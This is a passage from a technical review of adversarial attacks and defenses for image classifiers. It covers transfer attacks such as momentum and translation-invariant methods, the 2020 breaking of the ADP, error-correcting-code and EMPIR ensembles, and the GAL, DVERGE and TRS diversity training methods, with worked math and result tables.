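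Momentum alone made only a modest difference against ensemble adversarial training. With an ordinary Inception v3 as the source, it raised the success rate on an undefended Inception v4 from 22.8% for BIM to 48.8%, but the success rate on the three ensemble-adversarially trained networks was only 7.8% to 15.2%. The best single source, Inception ResNet v2, gave 15.7% to 26.1% on those three networks. To raise these rates, Dong and colleagues combined momentum with several sources.

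Attackers can combine the sources by averaging their probabilities, logits or losses. Dong and colleagues found that averaging logits worked best. In the competition, the third-place team in the targeted track found that averaging losses beat averaging probabilities. A likely reason is that the gradient of −log(average probability) weights each source roughly in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the source's probability for the target class. If p is 0.5 for one source and 0.001 for another, the first gets about 250 times as much weight, even though the second is the one the attack still has to fool. Averaging the losses changes the weight to 1 − p, which is larger for the second source.

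### Random transformations and shifts

Another way to avoid overfitting the source network is to change the image slightly before each gradient computation. Input-diversity attacks do this at random, for instance by resizing and padding the image. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks of the competition, used small random changes of perspective and maximized

(1/k) Σᵢ E[ J(fᵢ(T(x′)), y) ],

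the average loss over k source networks fᵢ and random transformations T. The calculation is the same as in EOT, but here the target need not use any randomness. The transformations only make the perturbation depend less on exact pixel positions in the source networks. Huang also dropped undefended networks from the later steps once the attack had fooled them. Two of the seven source networks were adversarially trained, and one of these was the released Inception ResNet v2.

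Translation-invariant attacks average over shifted copies of the image. Computing the gradient for every shift within a 15-by-15 window would take 225 computations per step. But shifting an image by a few pixels mostly just shifts its gradient, so the attacker can compute one gradient and blur it with a kernel W:

x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The blur spreads the perturbation over neighboring pixels, which helps when the target network relies on slightly different parts of the image than the source network does. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* combined this method with diverse inputs. The combined attack was computed on four ordinary networks and fooled eight defenses 82% of the time on average, without using any knowledge of how they worked.

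The next table shows success rates on the three ensemble-adversarially trained networks. The last row comes from *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022), which uses this attack as a baseline for a stronger one. The studies may have used different test images, so only large differences in the rates are meaningful.

| Attack | Source networks | Inception v3 (two frozen) | Inception v3 (three frozen) | Inception ResNet v2 |
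|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Inception v3 | 7.5% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| FGSM | Inception v3 | 11.3% | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| Momentum | Inception v3 | 15.1% | 15.2% | 7.8% |
| Momentum | Inception ResNet v2 | 26.1% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| Random changes of perspective | Seven, two adversarially trained | 62.8% | 58.1% | 87.4% (also a source) |
| Momentum and several transformations | Four ordinary | 91.3% | 90.1% | 86.6% |

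In the original evaluation, the strongest transfer attack lowered these networks' accuracy by only 7 to 10 percentage points. Five years later, an attacker with four ordinary networks and no access to the target could fool them about nine times in ten.

Researchers have kept improving how attackers combine source networks. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* that differences between the source networks' gradients can lead the attack to a poor local optimum. Their method reduces this variation instead of simply averaging the networks' outputs.

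### The designers' later view

In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper about the newer attacks. The strongest they knew of, by Wu and colleagues, uses the gradients that flow through a residual network's skip connections, which carry a signal past some of its layers. At ε = 16/255, this attack cut the accuracy of Tramèr and colleagues' best network to 22%, from the 73% they had originally measured.

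They maintained that their method still makes a network more robust to these attacks. But they also wrote that other researchers had since made adversarial training with iterative attacks work on ImageNet, and that this superseded their results. They considered iterative adversarial training the best approach against both white-box and black-box attackers. The iterative attack is strong enough to expose a distorted gradient during training, so there is less need to borrow perturbations from other models.

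### Defenses against transfer in 2025 and 2026

The high success rates in the table do not carry over to the strongest current defenses. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *RobustBlack* that researchers had tested recent black-box attacks mainly on weak defenses. They argue that earlier conclusions about transfer do not hold against more robust models, such as those in the RobustBench ranking. Researchers are still working on the attacks' update rule, as in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025).

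In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) describe adversarial training as still the standard defense, but one that takes a lot of computation. They looked for a defense that takes less by adjusting ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, but reduced robustness to attacks that query the target and adapt to its outputs. Raising the learning rate improved robustness to these query-based attacks by up to 28%.

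Their explanation is that a low learning rate produces a less smooth network, whose loss surface curves more sharply. Attackers usually compute their examples on smooth networks, whose gradients match this network's poorly, so fewer examples transfer. But the sharper curvature also brings adversarial examples closer to the original image, where an attacker who can query the network will find them. On this account, a low learning rate hides adversarial examples from transfer attacks without removing them, much as gradient masking hides them from white-box attacks.

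The mathematical part of the argument is less convincing than the experiments. Zimmer and Karame bound the probability of transfer by a sum of two fractions, one for the source and one for the target. The denominator for the target is

L − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε²,

where L is the network's smallest loss for a wrong label, B limits the length of its gradient, S is the greatest similarity between the two networks' gradients, and σ is the target's maximum curvature. A lower S makes the denominator larger and the bound tighter, as they say. But a less smooth network has a higher σ, which makes the denominator smaller and the bound looser. The bound therefore supports their claim only if the fall in gradient similarity outweighs the rise in curvature.

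A defender who expects both kinds of black-box attack has to compromise. Zimmer and Karame searched for settings that balance robustness to the two and reported better trade-offs than adversarial training or JPEG compression. The best trade-offs came from distributed systems, in which several machines train and run their own models.

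## Three diverse ensembles broken in 2020

Ensemble adversarial training uses its extra networks only during training. In 2019 and 2020, other researchers returned to combining networks at prediction time, but no longer relied on random initialization alone to make the members differ. One group trained the members to disagree about the wrong answers, another gave them different tasks, and a third stored the members' numbers at different precisions. Leading machine-learning conferences accepted papers on all three designs.

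In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all three ensembles. The group included Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, each of whom had helped develop a widely used attack.

### Simple attacks on complicated defenses

By 2020, almost every new defense came with results against adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defenses had become more robust as a result. They chose 13 and reported the outcome for every one. Their attacks used only well-known techniques and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. They concluded that designers had the right tools but had not used them well. All the designers who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

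They first read the paper and the code to find parts that could make an attack fail. Then they run the simplest attack that might work, usually PGD on the whole defense, and add complications only if it fails. The loss must be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always indicates a stronger attack. The average loss in the earlier two-pixel example was inconsistent because it was highest for a perturbation that fooled neither member. Finally, they check that the attack has converged by adding steps until accuracy stops falling, restarting from several random points, and trying a very different kind of attack.

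### ADP: disagreement about the wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained three networks together and averaged their probabilities. Modern networks are so accurate that making them disagree about the right answer would reduce accuracy too much. Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training therefore encourages them to disagree only about the remaining classes, whose probabilities Pang, Xu and colleagues call the non-maximal predictions.

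To measure this disagreement, take each member's list of probabilities, delete the true class, and scale the remaining nine numbers into a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

D = det(MᵀM).

This is the square of the volume that the vectors span. It is 1 if they are all perpendicular and 0 if two of them coincide. For two members, D = 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors. Suppose both members assign a probability of 0.7 to "frog" for a picture of a frog. If one assigns the remaining 0.3 to "cat" and the other assigns it to "deer", D is 1. If one assigns 0.2 to "cat" and 0.1 to "deer" and the other does the opposite, the cosine is 0.8 and D is 0.36. If they divide the 0.3 in the same way, D is 0.

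The members train on the loss

Σₖ Jₖ(x, y) − α · H(F) − β · log D,

where Jₖ is member k's cross-entropy loss, F is the average of the members' probabilities and H(F) = −Σⱼ Fⱼ log Fⱼ is its entropy, which grows as F spreads over more classes. Pang and colleagues used α = 2 and β = 0.5.

The entropy term is necessary because D depends only on how a member divides its leftover probability, not on how much is left over. Without the term, the members could shrink the leftover almost to nothing and still count as perfectly diverse. With α = 2, three members and ten classes, the theoretical optimum gives the true class a probability p that solves

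1/p = (2/3) · log(9p / (1 − p)),

so p is about 0.59. Each member then has three wrong classes to itself, gives each of them about 0.14, and gives the other six nothing. The grouping can differ from image to image, which is why the method is "adaptive".

This arrangement was meant to reduce transfer. A perturbation made for one member will probably push the image towards one of that member's likelier wrong classes. If the other members give that class almost no probability, it should be less likely to fool them. Pang and colleagues did find less transfer between ADP members than between ordinary ones. But the loss shapes predictions only on training images, not on perturbed ones. And an attacker who follows the gradient of the averaged output doesn't need a perturbation to transfer between members.

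Training with ADP took about 10% longer, and the ensemble's error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 6.56%, compared with 6.78% for an ensemble of three ordinary networks. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, the ADP ensemble's accuracy was 48.4%, while the ordinary ensemble's was 23.4%.

### From 48% to 0%

Nothing in ADP blocks gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues expected ordinary attacks to work if they ran long enough. Pang and colleagues had tested ADP against attacks with ten steps of size ε/10. As in Strauss and colleagues' tests, the steps add up to exactly ε, so a pixel that reverses direction even once can't reach the maximum allowed change.

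The random start in PGD makes this worse. A pixel that starts at −ε and needs to reach +ε gets only to zero after ten steps in the right direction. If the starting points are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, half the pixels cannot reach their target edge. This would explain why BIM, which starts from the original image, tended to do more damage than PGD, a result that Tramèr and colleagues found odd.

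They were also suspicious because ADP seemed to beat adversarial training at ε = 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%, though those figures come from different attacks. ADP led 31.0% to 27.8% under BIM but trailed 30.4% to 32.8% under PGD. Even a near tie was surprising, since ADP never trains on adversarial examples.

The table shows how accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 fell as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack on the released ensemble.

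| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD as originally run, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge attack added, 20 steps | 5% |
| Brendel and Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, so it had converged. But it still failed on a tenth of the images, all of which had adversarial examples within the budget. Convergence rules out too few steps as the cause, but PGD can still settle in a poor local maximum.

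### The Brendel and Bethge attack

PGD starts near the original image and moves outwards. The attack named after Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge starts far away, at an image that the classifier already gets wrong, and moves inwards. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Find a misclassified image, such as a real photograph of another class or the output of another attack.
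2. Search along the line between it and the original image for a point on the decision boundary.
3. Move along the boundary towards the original image, in steps, for as long as the distance keeps shrinking.

Let m(x) be the log-probability of the true class minus that of the likeliest wrong class, so that the boundary is where m = 0. At each step, the attack has a current point x̃ and chooses the move δ that minimizes the remaining distance

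‖x̃ + δ − x‖

under three conditions. The pixels must stay in the valid range, the squared length of δ must not exceed a limit r, and the move must satisfy

∇m(x̃) · δ = −m(x̃).

The last condition keeps the attack near the boundary, since m(x̃ + δ) is approximately m(x̃) + ∇m(x̃) · δ. (The published formula omits the minus sign.)

Suppose an image has two pixels, and m = 1 − 2u − v when the attacker changes them by u and v. The attack reaches the boundary at (0, 1), where the largest pixel change is 1. It then moves in steps of about 0.22 to (0.1, 0.8), (0.2, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.4), and finally to (⅓, ⅓). Every point lies on the boundary, and the largest change falls from 1 to ⅓. Moving further in the same direction would change the first pixel by more than ⅓, so the attack stops. It succeeds if the largest change at that point is within the budget.

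Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are more reliable near the decision boundary because two classes are nearly tied there, so the output is unlikely to be saturated. How much this helps depends on the model. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.33, accuracy was 60.1% under PGD and 49.1% under the new attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.03, the figures were 57.1% and 57.0%.

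For ADP, Tramèr and colleagues took their starting points from 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.15, 15 times the budget they were testing. A perturbation that large easily fools the ensemble, and the second attack then found smaller perturbations that still worked.

### Error-correcting output codes

Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, borrowed an idea from telecommunications, where a sender adds redundant bits to a message so the receiver can correct errors. Each class gets a codeword of +1s and −1s, which forms one row of a table. Each output of the ensemble learns one column, separating the classes marked +1 from those marked −1. Dietterich and Bakiri had introduced such codes for ordinary classification in the 1990s.

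Here is a small code for four classes, with seven bits:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Frog | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Ship | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| Truck | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |

The first bit, for example, separates frogs and trucks from airplanes and ships. Suppose the image is a ship, and an attacker flips this bit. The output is then + − + + − − +. It differs from the codeword for "ship" in one position, from "frog" and "truck" in three, and from "airplane" in five. The nearest codeword is still "ship", so the code corrects the error.

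If every pair of codewords differs in at least d bits, the code can correct any ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ errors. Here d is 4, so it can correct one error. If the attacker flips the third bit as well, the output is two bits away from both "ship" and "frog", and also flipping the fifth bit changes the prediction to "frog".

The real outputs are not exact bits. The defense passes each raw output z through tanh, an S-shaped (sigmoid) function with values between −1 and 1. It then gives class j, with codeword Cⱼ, a probability proportional to

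max(tanh(z) · Cⱼ, 0).

For exact bits, the product equals the number of bits minus twice the number of mismatches. In the example with one flipped bit, the product is 5 for "ship", 1 each for "frog" and "truck", and −3 for "airplane", so the probabilities are 5/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 0. The nearest codeword always has the largest product. Tramèr and colleagues print the rule as an arg max over distances, but it should be an arg min. An arg max would select the farthest codeword and classify the ship as an airplane.

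On CIFAR-10, Verma and Swami reported 57.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.031 with a 32-bit code, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The published NeurIPS meta-review (2019) called the results "very promising". Any two codewords in the 32-bit code differ in 16 bits, so the code can correct up to seven errors. But four networks produced eight bits each, so a single badly fooled network could get all eight wrong, one more than the code is guaranteed to correct.

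### Too much accuracy at ε = 0.5

Verma and Swami also plotted accuracy on MNIST against the perturbation budget, and Tramèr and colleagues noticed that accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. At that budget, an attacker can turn every digit into the same gray square. The most common digit makes up about 11% of the test set, so robust accuracy cannot be higher than that. On more than a quarter of the images, the attack had therefore failed even though the gray square would have worked.

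Verma and Swami knew about the gray square, but they read the graph as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy fell to nearly zero at still larger budgets. That test was too lenient, because an effective attack would have reduced accuracy to chance by ε = 0.5.

Tramèr and colleagues found the likely cause in the code. The program took the logarithm of the sigmoid's output and passed it through softmax, which normally turns logits into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. The first logarithm and the softmax cancel out in exact arithmetic, but on a computer each operation can lose information.

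When the model predicts a bit with very high confidence, the slope of tanh rounds to zero, as in the earlier sigmoid example. The most confident predictions cause a second problem, because their output can match one codeword exactly. The codewords in this design are perpendicular, so the output's dot product with every other codeword is then zero. Every wrong class gets a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

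To get a usable gradient, Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the extra logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares class scores directly. The score of class j becomes z · Cⱼ, so the lead of the true class y over a wrong class t is

z · (C_y − C_t).

Only the bits that differ between the two codewords affect this lead, and each contributes to the gradient no matter how confident its prediction is. The new loss lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to below 20% at ε = 0.031. The attack then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, used five random starts for each, and accepted any adversarial example found during the 100 steps, even if a later step lost it. These refinements brought accuracy below 5%.

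### Codes with separate networks

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, broke the defense independently. Their attack also works on the raw outputs z. For a target codeword t, it minimizes

‖δ‖₂ − λ · minᵢ(2tᵢzᵢ, c),

so each step concentrates on the bit that is furthest from its target value, until all bits pass a confidence threshold set by c. This is stricter than necessary, because an attacker can leave some bits wrong and still get the target class. They tested a 16-bit code with a separate network for every bit, and on CIFAR-10 they reached the chosen class up to 98.6% of the time. The typical change to a color value was about 0.012. Carlini and Wagner's attack, applied after the tanh and the comparison with the codewords, succeeded 92.6% of the time. With far fewer steps, the rates were 69.3%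 and 53.6%.

That attack had no fixed limit on any single pixel. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) tested separate networks at the usual budget of 0.031. They also changed the training loss so that pushing a bit's output past 1 in the right direction no longer lowers the loss, which pushes the networks less toward saturation. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest ℓ∞ attack.

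| Ensemble | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| 16 ordinary networks, averaged | 0.0% |
| 16-bit code, four bits per shared network | 1.4% |
| 16-bit code, one network per bit | 26.4% |
| 32-bit code, four bits per shared network | 3.3% |
| 32-bit code, one network per bit | 25.0% |

The comparison suggests that separate networks matter much more than longer codewords. The absolute figures are less certain. Philippon and Gagné used 200 steps of PGD but did not target each wrong class in turn, a technique that had helped lower the original defense's accuracy from just under 20% to below 5%. The 26.4% is therefore only an upper bound.

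Their results also depended on the small implementation choice of which image PGD returned. The 16-bit code with separate networks kept 41.1% accuracy when PGD returned only its final image, but 26.4% when it returned the last successful one. On about 15% of the test images, the attack had found an adversarial example and then moved away from it.

Work on the idea continues, as in *Contrastive ECOC* (2025), which learns the codes.

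### EMPIR: members with low precision

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, combined one ordinary network with two that store their numbers in only a few bits. A k-bit network rounds a value a between 0 and 1 to

round((2ᵏ − 1) · a) / (2ᵏ − 1).

With two bits, the only possible values are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Activations of 0.40 and 0.45 both become ⅓, so a small change in the input may disappear. Low-precision networks had looked more robust than ordinary ones in earlier tests, but they were less accurate on unaltered images. The ensemble included an ordinary network to restore that accuracy, and the three members decided by majority vote. The two low-precision networks added less than 25% to the computation and memory of a single network, far less than an ordinary ensemble requires.

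In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) found that one-bit networks resisted some attacks better than ordinary networks but were only as robust in the worst case. They also warned that some one-bit networks mask their gradients and give a false sense of security. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) reduced the accuracy of low-precision networks to 0%.

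EMPIR's published results were modest under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, it kept 13.55% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, compared with 10.69% for a single ordinary network. The advantage was much larger under Carlini and Wagner's attack (48.51% versus 13.38%). An undefended network should not keep 10.69% accuracy under PGD at three times the usual ε, so the baseline result was already a sign that the attack was weak.

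Tramèr and colleagues first suspected the rounding, which has no useful gradient, but the released code already replaced it with a smooth approximation, as BPDA does. The attack's weakness could instead come from which members' gradients it used, though nobody isolated the cause. At each step, Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of only those members that voted for the winning class. Suppose all three members start out correct and the attack fools one of them. The true class still wins by two votes to one, so the next steps use only the other two members' gradients. Nothing then keeps the first member fooled, and it may return to the right answer while the attack works on the others.

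Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities of all three members and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss of that average. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. Every perturbation allowed at 0.031 is also allowed at the original budget of 0.1, so the true accuracy there is also at most 1.5%, not 13.55%.

They knew that this loss broke their rule about consistency. Suppose two members give a wrong class a probability of 0.6 and the true class 0.4, while the third gives the true class 0.99. The vote is already wrong, but the average probability of the true class is still about 0.60, so the attack keeps modifying an image that already fools the ensemble. They planned to design a better loss if the simple one failed, but the simple one worked.

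### Why the original attacks failed

The original attack on ADP stopped too early, the arithmetic of the error-correcting code hid the gradient, and the original attack on EMPIR did not consistently target the whole ensemble. In the two cases with intermediate results, basic repairs to the attack accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. For ADP, larger steps alone removed 22 of the 48 points, more steps removed another 16, and the Brendel and Bethge attack was needed only for the last seven. For the error-correcting code, the new loss removed at least 37 of 57 points.

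Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed automatic tests for such faults. One test checks convergence by recording the lowest value L̂ that the attacker's loss has reached after each step (here a lower loss means a stronger attack). For an attack of n steps, it computes

D = |L̂ₙ − L̂ₙ₋₁₀| / (max L̂ − min L̂),

the share of all progress that came in the last ten steps. If D is 1% or more, the attack was still improving and needs more steps. The original attack on ADP had only ten steps, so D would be 1 on any image where it made progress at all.

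A second test checks for gradients that are exactly zero or cannot be computed. It could have exposed the problem with the error-correcting code, but it would miss gradients that are tiny or misleading. A third test checks for perturbations that fool the model used to compute the gradient but not the real defense. It suits EMPIR less well because the set of members used to compute the gradient changed during the attack. Pintor and colleagues also found that the PGD implementations in four popular software libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded. The same fault greatly affected Philippon and Gagné's results.

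Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defenses. The automatic tests can detect a failed attack, but Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that finding a better loss for a particular defense is hard to automate.

A defense that fails against white-box attackers could still be useful against weaker ones. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defenses, including ADP and the error-correcting code, against attackers who could not see the weights. Some of these attackers trained a substitute model on labels from the defense, then used adversarial examples made for the substitute to attack the defense. Seven of the nine defenses improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

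## Training members to have different weaknesses: GAL, DVERGE, TRS and the MORA attack

ADP shapes what the members predict on ordinary images, in the hope that attacks will transfer less between them. Three other methods target transfer more directly. The gradient alignment loss (GAL) pushes the members' gradients apart, TRS does the same and also smooths their loss surfaces, and DVERGE trains each member on images that mislead the others. GAL and DVERGE were mainly meant to stop black-box attackers, who depend on transfer, while TRS was also meant to resist white-box attacks.

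### GAL: pushing gradients apart

If two members' gradients point the same way, a perturbation that raises one member's loss also raises the other's. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, use the cosine similarity of the gradients to estimate how far two members share their weaknesses. They combine the similarities of all pairs into one penalty,

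GAL = log Σ (over pairs a < b) exp( cos(∇J_a, ∇J_b) ),

and train the M members on their average loss plus a multiple of it:

(1/M) Σᵢ Jᵢ + λ · GAL, with λ = 0.5.

Ideally the penalty would depend only on the most similar pair. But the maximum similarity over all pairs is not a smooth function, which slows training, so the penalty uses this formula instead.

The replacement is loose because cosines vary only between −1 and 1. For three members with perpendicular gradients, GAL is log 3, or 1.10. If two members have identical gradients and the third has the opposite gradient, GAL is only slightly worse, at 1.24, even though any small perturbation that raises the first member's loss also raises the second's.

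There is also a limit to how far apart the members' gradients can point. Two gradients can be exactly opposite, but the average cosine between pairs of M gradients can't fall below −1/(M − 1), which is −0.5 for three members and −0.25 for five. *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) criticizes GAL for ignoring this limit and for not balancing the lengths of the members' gradients.

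### How much different gradients can buy

Linear members show what perpendicular gradients are worth. Suppose an attacker can fool any single member by moving the image a Euclidean distance d along that member's gradient, whose direction is the unit vector uᵢ. To fool all M members, a perturbation δ must satisfy uᵢ · δ ≥ d for every i. If the directions are perpendicular, then

‖δ‖² ≥ Σᵢ (uᵢ · δ)² ≥ M · d²,

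and δ = d · Σᵢ uᵢ reaches this minimum. Fooling all M members therefore takes √M times the distance needed for one. That is 1.7 times for three members, and a tenfold increase would take 100 members. A majority vote gains less, because the attacker has to fool only two members out of three, which takes √2, or 1.4, times the distance.

If every pair of gradients has the same cosine c, the distance for fooling all of them is

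d · √( M / (1 + (M − 1)c) ).

With three members and c = 0.5, the gain is only a factor of 1.2. As c approaches −1/(M − 1), the distance grows without limit, because the gradients then add up to zero and no perturbation can raise every loss. Real networks are not linear, so their gradients change as the image changes, and this protection may not last. Dbouk and Shanbhag warned that gradients that cancel can also mislead PGD.

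The √M gain applies to Euclidean distance, but most evaluations use an ℓ∞ budget, which limits the change to each pixel to ε. An attacker can then shift a linear member's score by up to ε · ‖wᵢ‖₁, where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Members that use disjoint sets of pixels, like the earlier pair that used different halves of the image, have perpendicular gradients. But the attacker can shift all their scores by the full amount at once, so the ensemble gains no robustness.

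Other perpendicular gradients do make the attack harder under the same budget. Suppose one member has weights (1, 1) on two pixels, another has weights (1, −1), and the attacker must raise each score by t. Raising either score alone requires a change of t/2 per pixel. Raising both requires δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ t and δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ t, so δ₁ must be at least t, twice the change needed for one member. The cosine is zero both here and in the example with disjoint pixels, so cosine similarity alone doesn't determine the gain under an ℓ∞ budget.

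Even a 1.7-fold gain would be small in practice. An ordinary three-member ensemble on CIFAR-10 keeps about 1% accuracy under a white-box attack at ε = 0.01, and the usual perturbation budget is three times as large.

### What GAL achieved

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only black-box attacks. They trained ordinary five-member ensembles, made adversarial examples on them with five attacks, and tested them on separately trained ensembles of the same architecture. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ensembles of ResNet-20, a small residual network, under the most damaging of the five attacks.

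| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

GAL helped, but ensemble adversarial training helped more, with a smaller loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Some of GAL's gain may also come from noise, because Kariyappa and Qureshi trained the GAL ensembles partly on noisy copies of the images and don't mention doing so for the ordinary ensembles. In Strauss and colleagues' tests, training with such noise had helped even a single network.

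### DVERGE: training on each other's misleading features

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from an explanation of adversarial examples that Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. Images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice and small perturbations can change. Networks learn these "non-robust features" because they improve accuracy on ordinary images, and networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same ones. Adversarial training forces a network to stop using these features, while DVERGE lets each member keep some as long as the other members rely on different ones.

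To find the features that mislead member j, the method takes two training images, say a ship xₛ and a frog x. It then searches near the ship for an image that member j processes like the frog:

x′ⱼ = the z that minimizes ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖², subject to ‖z − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here fⱼ is the output of one of the member's inner layers, which the method picks at random for each pass through the training data. The result still looks like a ship, but member j will probably label it a frog. The other members then learn to label it a ship. Each member i minimizes the average of

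Σ (over j ≠ i) Jᵢ(x′ⱼ, yₛ),

where yₛ is the correct label, "ship". Yang and colleagues first considered rewarding member i for a high loss on the label "frog", but that loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge.

DVERGE trains the members in turn and generates new images from the other members' current weights for each update. Ensemble adversarial training instead trains one network on perturbations computed on frozen networks. Training three members took 10.5 hours with DVERGE, 7.5 with GAL and 11.5 with adversarial training, compared with one hour for ordinary training.

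DVERGE greatly reduced transfer between ensemble members. At ε = 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one of three members also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. In the GAL ensemble, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members, perhaps because the GAL formula penalizes a single closely matched pair only mildly. A five-member DVERGE ensemble trained with larger perturbations also had such a pair, with 79% of the second member's adversarial examples fooling the fourth.

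### Black-box and white-box results for DVERGE

Yang and colleagues' black-box test was stricter than the one for GAL. They made 30 adversarial versions of each image and counted the image as correct only if the ensemble labeled all 30 correctly. In one version, the attacker trained ordinary ensembles as substitutes. In a harder version, the attacker knew which defense the target used and trained substitutes with the same method. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of eight-member ensembles.

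| Training | Unaltered | Black-box, ordinary substitutes, ε = 0.03 | Black-box, same-method substitutes, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | – | 2.8% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 74.9% | – | 70.9% | 48.9% |
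| DVERGE and adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | – | 72.3% | 40.8% |

Against ordinary substitute models, DVERGE came within ten points of adversarial training, and its accuracy on unaltered images was almost 12 points higher. But its black-box accuracy fell from 65.0% to 32.0% when the attacker knew only the training method, so the higher figure depends partly on keeping that method secret.

DVERGE's advantage was smaller in the white-box test. It did better than the other methods that don't use adversarial training, but at ε = 0.03 its accuracy was only 10.7%, against 48.9% for adversarial training. Yang and colleagues expected this, because DVERGE spreads the weaknesses among the members without removing them, and a white-box attacker can target several at once.

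Increasing a DVERGE ensemble from three members to eight raised its black-box accuracy against ordinary substitutes from 51.0% to 65.0% and its white-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 from 2.2% to 10.7%. The same increase lowered GAL's black-box accuracy from 39.8% to 21.7%.

The white-box attack used 50 steps of PGD with five random starts. Increasing the steps to 1,000 lowered DVERGE's accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so the attack had converged. But PGD had also converged against ADP and still missed adversarial examples for a tenth of the images.

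### TRS: bounds on transfer

Perpendicular gradients at one point are weak evidence of how the members behave a short distance away. Two decision boundaries can zigzag close together while meeting at right angles almost everywhere, so a slightly larger step crosses both. *TRS* (2021) therefore argues that the members must also be smooth, meaning their gradients change slowly as the image changes.

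The paper supports this with two bounds on the probability that a targeted attack transfers from a network F to a network G. Transfer here means that both networks label the original image correctly and both give the attacker's chosen class for the altered one. The upper bound is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ L − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² ].

ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses on unaltered images, and L is the smallest loss either network gives the target class on any unaltered image. B is the greatest length of their gradients, S the greatest cosine similarity between them, and β the fastest rate at which either gradient can change. The budget ε is Euclidean and must be small enough to keep the denominator positive. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. A perturbation that has to work on both networks can do no better than split that angle,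 so it is at least this poorly aligned with one of them.

According to the bound, transfer is less likely when the networks are accurate, their gradients are short and dissimilar, and their loss surfaces are smooth. But gradient similarity has only a modest effect. With L = 5, εB = 1, βε² = 0.5 and average losses that add up to 0.2, changing the gradients from identical (S = 1) to perpendicular (S = 0) lowers the bound only from 8% to 7.2%. The bound that Zimmer and Karame used in 2025 has nearly the same form.

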